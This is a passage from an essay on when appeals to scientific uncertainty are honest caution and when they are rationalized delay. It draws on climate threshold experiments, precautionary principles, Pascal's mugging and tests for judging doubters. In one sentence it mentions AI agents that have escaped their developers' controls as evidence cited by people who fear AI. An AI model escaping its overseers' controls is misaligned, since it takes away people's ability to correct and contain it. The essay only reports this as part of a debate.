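| 150 | €10–20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| 100–200 | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| 100–200 | €10–20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Uncertainty about the size of the loss didn't make groups more likely to fail, but uncertainty about the threshold, the total they had to give to avoid the loss, made almost all of them fail. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 gave so little that failure was certain, and the other four still had at least an 80% chance of failing. These 20 groups set higher targets than the other groups but gave only about half as much as those groups did. When the threshold was known and the loss was fixed, two groups failed, and in each a single player had given far less than promised.

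### Why nobody has to fool themselves

The payoffs explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is 150 and nine players have each given 15 chips. The tenth player can complete the total by giving 15 too, which costs €6 and returns €0.75, so avoiding a €15 loss costs €5.25. Giving the chips would still be worthwhile if the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, which is why uncertainty about the loss made no difference. Similarly, every value in the ranges for p in the first section supports the same choice.

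If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. Each chip also pays every player €0.05, so a player who spends €1 on a chip gets back €0.20, while the group gets €2. If everyone gave all 20 chips, each player would leave with €30, including a €20 reserve that couldn't be spent on chips, compared with €16 if nobody gave anything, but each player would do even better by letting the others pay.

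A player who fully understands the game and wants to make as much money as possible will give nothing. The players did seem to understand it. In a questionnaire afterwards, their average guesses about the threshold were close to the true average, so they had not persuaded themselves that it was low, whereas people in earlier experiments who shared a resource of unknown size tended to overestimate it and take too much. Many of Barrett and Dannenberg's players were more generous than self-interest would suggest. Only about a third gave nothing, and somewhat more gave exactly ten chips, the number they could buy cheaply.

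Better science would help if it reduced the uncertainty enough. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, one more chip within the range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the player who buys it. This is more than the €1 it costs only if w is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with five versions of the game and 100 students in each:

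| Threshold | Groups that gave enough to be sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the second row still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss, while all ten groups in the third row were certain to incur it. The first and last rows match the 2012 results so closely that they may come from the same games. The middle rows are new and fit the prediction well.

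This weakens the case for waiting for more research to make an agreement easier. Even if research narrowed the range of uncertainty from 100 chips to 20, the groups would still fail. Barrett told Climate Central that scientists will never bring the uncertainty about real climate thresholds close to zero.

Knowing that a threshold exists may still help. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes that groups cooperate more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none. In another version of the game, groups did worst when they knew neither the threshold nor the odds, but they coped better if players offered early to contribute and shared the cost fairly.

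Barrett and Dannenberg recommend changing the incentives instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol did this by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. A country that loses more from the restrictions than it saves by staying out will want to join as long as enough others do, whatever it thinks of the science. An appeal to honesty would not have that effect on a government that is already honest about the uncertainty but prefers that others pay.

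### From students to governments and firms

The experiments on excuses show that people can lean toward a convenient reading of uncertainty without encouragement. Philosophers who discuss moral corruption mean this kind of sincere but self-serving reasoning. It may describe a minister who dreads the cost of a policy, or the managers at DuPont who kept believing there was time to wait. It describes the tobacco companies less well, because their private assessments were fairly accurate and they distorted what they told the public.

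Nobody knows whether the effect grows or shrinks when billions of dollars are at stake instead of ten. A larger sum is a stronger temptation, but it also justifies hiring people to check the reasoning. Governments have opposition parties and scientific advisers who can object to a convenient reading of the evidence, whereas Exley's students decided alone and anonymously. But organizations can also make the bias worse, because managers can choose their advisers and employees may learn which conclusions are welcome. An experiment on individual students cannot show which of these influences is stronger.

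The experiments also can't reveal a particular speaker's motives. Exley could infer excuses only because the same students valued the same lotteries with and without a reason to value them less. A government that cites uncertainty about a treaty has usually made only one such decision, and an average difference of 10 or 15 percentage points among students doesn't show that the government is making excuses.

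The threshold games carry over somewhat better, because their result depends mainly on how costs compare with benefits, so multiplying every sum by a billion would leave the incentives unchanged. The games also resemble what happened after 2009, when governments endorsed a limit of 2°C in the Copenhagen Accord and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. But there are many other explanations for that, including the cost of the cuts and opposition at home. Countries also differ in wealth and in how much they have to lose, and they meet year after year, so they can reward or punish one another in ways the students could not. Barrett and Dannenberg say that applying their dividing line to the real climate would require more sophisticated models and further research.

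## Tests for telling caution from rationalized delay

Nobody can run an experiment like Exley's on a government, so philosophers have looked for other ways to recognize an excuse. Some describe conditions in which people should act without knowing the odds. When those conditions are met, anyone who still wants to wait needs a reason other than uncertainty. Others look at the doubters and how they behave.

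### Why delay suits the people who decide

Gardiner (2006), in *A Perfect Moral Storm*, explains why climate change tempts people to misuse uncertainty. The present generation gets the cheap energy, while later generations suffer most of the damage, partly because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. Gardiner quotes an estimate that 17–33% of the carbon from fossil fuels will still be there in a thousand years.

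Suppose each generation can gain 10 by polluting, but doing so harms the next generation by 30. If every generation pollutes, each one after the first ends up with −20, instead of the zero it would have had if none had polluted. But each generation is still 10 better off if it pollutes, whatever the others do. Future generations can't deter earlier ones with threats, as countries in a similar situation can deter one another with trade sanctions.

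Gardiner calls this danger moral corruption, roughly the habit of reasoning badly about what we owe others because it suits us. He lists unreasonable doubt and selective attention among its forms. Without lying, a politician can dwell on the uncertainties and the cost of acting, both of which are real, and say little about what scientists agree on. A generation can negotiate weak agreements, celebrate them, and never admit even to itself that it is taking advantage of its successors. Gardiner suspects that scholars do something similar when they treat climate change purely as a bargaining problem between countries and assume that each government represents its future citizens.

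The temptation to leave a problem to later generations explains why people would want an excuse for delay, but they would be just as reluctant to pay for protection against an imaginary threat. The explanation also fits some cases better than others, since officials in 1976 could not have left swine flu to their grandchildren.

*Reflecting on A Perfect Moral Storm* (Gardiner, 2013) suggests an easier test, which is whether the demand for delay weakens as the uncertainty shrinks. If it doesn't, uncertainty probably wasn't the reason for it. Gardiner criticizes a study that saw better understanding of the science as the key to a climate agreement. If governments mainly serve their present citizens, a weak agreement may be what they want, and better science won't change that. Governments may also delay for reasons other than selfishness toward later generations. Even when they understand a danger,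 they may wait for others to pay, as many players did in the threshold games.

### Conditions for acting without the odds

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), Gardiner looks for cases in which maximin, or choosing the option with the least bad worst case, is clearly sensible. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, repeats Gardiner's opening example, in which option A brings you either $100 or a bullet, and option B either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the obvious choice. But following maximin can also be foolish. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5. Someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a chance of 15 to raise the worst outcome from 5 to 6.

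Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases that meet four conditions, adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The threats are realistic.

Under the first condition, ignorance of the odds is part of the case for acting, so someone who wants to wait has to dispute one of the other three conditions. Gardiner thinks arguments about climate change are really disputes over those conditions, such as which outcomes are unacceptable, and that the people arguing could accept the principle itself.

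Steel objects that the conditions cover only easy decisions. On his reading, they require a precaution that is certain to prevent the catastrophe and requires giving up almost nothing, which nearly every decision rule would recommend. They therefore give no guidance when the precaution might fail or would require a large sacrifice. The main difficulty is the second condition, that people care little about what they would give up. People care a great deal about what they would lose by closing coal plants, and someone who expects AI to cure diseases will not consider those cures a small loss.

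The objection is fair if the principle is meant to decide policy. It matters less if we only want to recognize an excuse, because opposing even a cheap and effective precaution suggests that uncertainty isn't the real reason for delay. The tobacco companies, for example, fought a plain public warning.

Thalos (2009) argues in *There is no core to precaution* that no single rule could capture what people mean by precaution. Thalos compares precaution to navigation, in which different practices suit different stages, from first meeting a problem to resolving it. A ship's captain in fog, for instance, might post a lookout, slow down and keep enough room to turn, none of which is a weaker or stronger version of another.

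MacLeod, in *Unifying the Precautionary Principle*, had earlier looked for the one element shared by all versions of the principle, and found that they all call for steps against possible harm in the face of uncertainty. But he also had to sort them into three groups: direct restrictions, shifting the burden of proof, and preferring false alarms to missed warnings. Each group had its own scale of strictness, which seems to support Thalos more than unity. Steel worries that if nothing connects the various practices, as views like Thalos's suggest, "precautionary" becomes an empty label and a treaty that calls for precaution doesn't specify any particular action.

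We can test an appeal to uncertainty without settling that dispute, but Thalos's point does mean that we can't reject monitoring just because a danger fails Gardiner's conditions for drastic action. Such a danger may still justify monitoring even if it doesn't justify a ban.

### Shue's substitute for a probability

Shue (2015), in *Uncertainty as the Reason for Action*, accepts that uncertainty is often a good reason to do nothing. Action might make matters worse, it might be unnecessary, or it might mean doing more than one's fair share. But he thinks people must act promptly when three conditions hold together:

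1. The possible loss is massive.
2. Scientists understand the mechanism that would cause it, and the conditions that set the mechanism off are building up.
3. The cost of prevention is not excessive.

Past that point, Shue says, we should ignore how probable the loss is and keep making it less likely, stopping only when further protection would cost too much or compelling evidence shows that the probability is low. He insists that an unknown probability is not the same as a small one.

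Shue's other main argument is that the last chance to prevent a disaster can pass unnoticed, decades or centuries before the disaster begins. His example is the West Antarctic Ice Sheet. In 2007 the IPCC did not consider its collapse likely in the 21st century. Shue concluded from studies published in 2014 that the collapse had already become irreversible, although it would probably take another two or three centuries. His wording is firmer than that of his sources, since one study's title includes the words "potentially under way". But his argument requires only a serious chance that people have missed such a moment without knowing it.

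Shue's conditions give sensible results in two of the earlier cases. CFCs met the second condition by the early 1980s, because chemists understood how chlorine destroys ozone and the gases were accumulating. Swine flu did not meet it in October 1976, because the virus had not reappeared anywhere and so nothing was accumulating.

Shue's three conditions for requiring action work less well for tobacco. In 1950 nobody knew which substance in smoke caused cancer, so a company could have said that the mechanism was not well understood. But Shue claims only that the conditions are enough to require action, not that action is wrong without them. Strong statistics can justify a warning even when the mechanism is unknown.

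### When the precaution is dangerous too

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) criticizes a strong form of precaution, which calls for regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that this rule forbids every option, including doing nothing.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in American drinking water. By the worst estimate, the old limit of 50 parts per billion might kill more than 100 people a year. A proposed limit of 10 would cost over $200 million a year and might save as few as six. Spending that much could also kill people by making them poorer. Estimates range from one death per $7 million to one per $50 million, so $200 million might cause 4 to 29 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher water bills would drive people to private wells,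 which contain a lot of arsenic. Sunstein doesn't vouch for any of these figures, but a rule that forbids anything with a plausible risk of deaths would forbid both limits.

He thinks people overlook this because they look at one danger at a time, mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, and underestimate the dangers of nature compared with those of new technology. The first two habits can favor delay as easily as regulation, as when an official considers only the cost of a new rule and neglects the danger it addresses.

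Steel points out that requiring a minimum of evidence before the rule applies isn't enough to fix it, because the side effects of the precaution may meet the same minimum. He also rejects the option of ignoring side effects. Antibiotics before surgery protect the patient from infection but also help to breed resistant bacteria, and a hospital that sets its policy without considering resistance is ignoring a harm.

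Steel's own answer is that no version of the principle may recommend a precaution that the same version forbids. Among the precautions that pass this test, people should choose the cheapest. In practice, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they first choose a safety target, and then the least demanding standard of evidence that doesn't make the principle contradict itself.

Suppose, in the arsenic case, that the rule forbids anything that might plausibly kill 20 people a year. It then forbids both the old limit, which might kill 100, and the new one, which might kill 29. Now suppose the rule requires stronger evidence. If only the arsenic studies meet the higher standard, the rule consistently favors the new limit. If only the studies linking spending to deaths meet it, the rule favors the old limit. If neither set of studies does, the rule provides no guidance.

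Consistency therefore stops people from using one standard for the danger and another for the remedy, but they can still choose a convenient standard for both. In the example, someone who wanted the new limit could raise the threshold from 20 deaths to 50, which would rule out only the old limit. Someone who wanted delay could ask for evidence so strong that nothing would ever meet the standard. Steel tries to prevent this second kind of manipulation by also requiring that uncertainty not lead to endless delay. Both kinds are harder if people agree on the standard before they see the numbers.

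### Sunstein's later defense of maximin

Sunstein has since defended worst-case thinking within limits. In *Maximin* (2020), he still calls the maximin rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, but finds it attractive in four situations. In the first, the worst case is terrible and fairly likely. In the second, it is unlikely but so terrible that the expected loss is still large. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same advice in both. The third is a fat tail, in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones. The fourth is Knightian uncertainty.

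This is more compatible with his earlier attack than it looks. A rule that forbids every option with a possible disaster can leave people with nothing to choose, whereas maximin always allows the option with the least bad worst case. But maximin gives little help when the worst cases are about equally bad, as when AI might cause human extinction but might also prevent an extinction from some other cause.

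Sunstein sees further problems where a precaution would be extremely expensive, would create unknown dangers, or would give up a small chance of an enormous benefit, which he calls a "miracle". His 2024 essay imagines a new technology whose costs might be anywhere from nothing to $900 billion, or even human extinction, and whose benefits are just as uncertain. The break-even formula can't settle such a case. Sunstein has no solution, and calls the end of the essay a "mildly desperate" request for help from decision theorists.

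*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes disliking unknown probabilities from giving worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the second is the better basis for precaution. If that is right, people can argue for protection against the worst case without having to show that the odds are unknown.

### If any story will do

Suppose a stranger demands 10 from you and says that refusing will cause a disaster costing a trillion. By the break-even formula, you should pay if the claim has more than a one in a hundred billion chance of being true. If you hesitate, the stranger can raise the figure to ten trillion, and the threshold falls to a tenth of that chance, although you have learned nothing. Critics of precaution take this objection from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible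 reward is infinite.

Some versions of the precautionary principle are vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands money to prevent a disaster. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version that rules out any option with a nonzero probability of a sufficiently bad outcome. This would rule out refusing to pay, but if a second stranger warned that paying the first would cause the disaster, it would rule out paying too. Both this problem and Sunstein's complaint about paralysis arise because, when the bar for taking a threat seriously is very low, people can find a threat that counts against any option.

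Gardiner's fourth condition, that threats be realistic, is meant to make the test stricter, but it is hard to define "realistic" without using probabilities that nobody has. Resnik, whose view the same encyclopedia reports, would ask whether scientific arguments, such as analogy with known cases or coherence with accepted theory, support the threat. He adds that a threat can be plausible in this sense even if we think it will almost certainly never happen. A clever person could probably invent a threat that meets this standard.

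In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that people must take some things for granted, such as that the Earth has existed for more than fifty years, before they can investigate anything. This may excuse us from worrying about threats that contradict such assumptions, but it is less useful against a supposed threat that contradicts nothing we know and has no evidence behind it. For those cases, Read relies on science to show that the possibility is real and not merely logical, so his argument also depends on evidence.

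Shue's second condition, which he calls his "anti-paranoia requirement", is a better reply. The stranger can make the claimed disaster bigger by adding zeros, but can't make carbon dioxide accumulate or an ice sheet retreat by talking, and anyone can measure those things. However, some real dangers will fail the test, including any whose mechanism is a surprise. Before 1985, for example, nobody could have described the process behind the Antarctic ozone hole.

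People can also disagree about how well they must understand the mechanism. Those who fear AI can point to its growing abilities and to agents that have escaped their developers' controls, while skeptics can answer that nobody knows how this would lead to extinction. Both sides can use Shue's condition to find something to investigate, though it doesn't settle their disagreement.

The mechanism test also leaves open how much to spend. Two dangers might both pass it although one is a thousand times as likely as the other, and a government that can't afford full protection against both has to compare them. Even whether a cost is "not excessive" seems to depend on the odds, since a trillion dollars might be reasonable for removing a 10% chance of catastrophe but absurd for removing a one-in-a-billion chance. The test is a good way to decide which threats deserve attention, but it can't replace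 rough probabilities altogether.

### Judging the doubters

Another test is whether the person expressing doubt is doing harm. The philosophers Biddle and Leuschner proposed criteria for recognizing harmful dissent in science, but Intemann and de Melo-Martín argue that no such criteria are reliable. The earlier sections provide cases for testing three obvious criteria.

The first test is who funds the source. It would rightly have made people wary of the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, but it would also have made them wary of Wilhelm Hueper, who had the committee's support and was right about asbestos.

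Another test is whether dissenters follow the accepted standards of research. The American Tobacco Company's studies of its own workers fail this test because they used a misleading comparison. But standards change, and early researchers who used statistics to link cigarettes to lung cancer could also have failed, because few people then accepted statistics as a way to explain a disease.

The third test is who would suffer if the dissenters were wrong. Doubt looks more suspect when a company keeps the profits and the public bears the danger. That describes the tobacco firms, but also nearly every manufacturer that defends a product, including a harmless one. Companies that sold saccharin had an interest in doubting that it caused cancer in people, and they seem to have been right.

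Even a fairly accurate criterion can mislead. Suppose a criterion flags 90% of bad-faith dissenters and wrongly flags 10% of honest ones. If 10 of every 100 dissenters are acting in bad faith, it flags 9 of them and 9 of the 90 honest ones, so half of the dissenters it flags are honest. If 50 of every 100 are acting in bad faith, 90% of the dissenters it flags are acting in bad faith. How far we can trust the criterion therefore depends on how common bad faith is, which is roughly what we were trying to find out by using it.

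That would be good enough for deciding whose data to audit, since an audit does an honest researcher little harm, but not for deciding whom to ignore. So Intemann and de Melo-Martín's conclusion is persuasive if the criteria are meant to exclude people from a debate, and less so if they are meant only to guide scrutiny.

A bad motive and a bad argument can each occur without the other. A company may raise a sound objection purely to protect its profits, and the objection needs the same answer as if a disinterested professor had raised it. A sincere person may repeat a long-refuted argument. If Gardiner is right about moral corruption, many people who use uncertainty as an excuse don't know they are doing it, so asking them about their motives would reveal nothing. Questions about things that other people can check are more useful.

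### Four questions

One test is whether a person who asks for proof of the danger also asks for equally good proof of the costs of acting. Gardiner observes that the consequences of action tend to look large and concrete, while those of inaction look vague. This makes it easy to treat only the danger as uncertain. Yet early claims about the cost of giving up CFCs were no better supported than the estimates of ozone loss.

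Demanding equal proof for both sides may be too much, however. A water company can get a quotation for new filters but can only estimate the deaths they would prevent. Acting needlessly may also be a more or less serious mistake than failing to act, and it is reasonable to demand more evidence before risking the worse one. So an unequal standard doesn't prove bad faith, but anyone who uses one should be able to say which mistake is worse and why. When the danger is a catastrophe, the answer will often justify requiring less proof of the danger.

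One test is whether the person has said in advance what evidence would be enough to justify acting. Russell Alexander did this for the swine flu vaccine. DuPont promised to act on "reputable evidence" without saying what would qualify. Setting the standard early may matter because, in Haisley and Weber's experiments, people stopped interpreting ambiguity in their own favor when they had to stand by a view they had formed earlier.

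A list of results that would require action can leave out important evidence that nobody expected. A list drawn up in 1980 would not have mentioned a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. A company might also work to stay just short of a published threshold, or propose a threshold that nothing could reach. The first two problems are smaller if any result on the list is enough to require action but other results can count too. An unreachable threshold is easier to detect, because we can test the proposed standard against a danger that turned out to be real. If the standard would have left the harm of smoking unproven even after the Surgeon General's report of 1964, it is too strict.

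One test is whether anyone is looking for that evidence, since someone who really wants an answer should want the research that could supply it. But research is also one of the easiest ways to look busy. Read complains that people keep calling for more of it until we know enough to be "entitled" to act. Official American guidance in effect until 2023 let agencies consider deferring a decision to wait for better data, but it included a warning that delay and further study both have costs.

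Funding research is weak evidence that a doubter is being cautious rather than stalling, as the tobacco companies showed. It also matters whether the study could produce a result its sponsor dislikes, and whether the sponsor could then suppress that result. Asking whether doubters fund research can also be unfair to those who have no laboratory or budget, such as state legislators. They can still support rules that require others to test and report, and a legislator who says the evidence is too thin but votes against collecting more should explain why.

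One test is whether the evidence can arrive in time to be useful. Gardiner points out that by the time people notice the effects of greenhouse gases, they have already committed themselves to much more warming. Even excellent evidence may be of no use if it comes after what Shue describes as the last opportunity to act.

People rarely know when their last opportunity to act will be. Sunstein notes that officials should in principle weigh the harms of delay against its benefits, but that the lack of information that makes delay attractive also probably makes this calculation impossible. People can just as easily claim that everything must be decided at once, as David Sencer did over swine flu in 1976.

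It helps to ask separately whether each step can wait, because some can be delayed without much loss and others, like ordering the eggs for a vaccine, can't. Even when nobody knows how long a step will remain possible, the danger may be too improbable to justify taking it. But anyone who argues this is making a claim about the odds, so they can't also argue that the odds are unknown.
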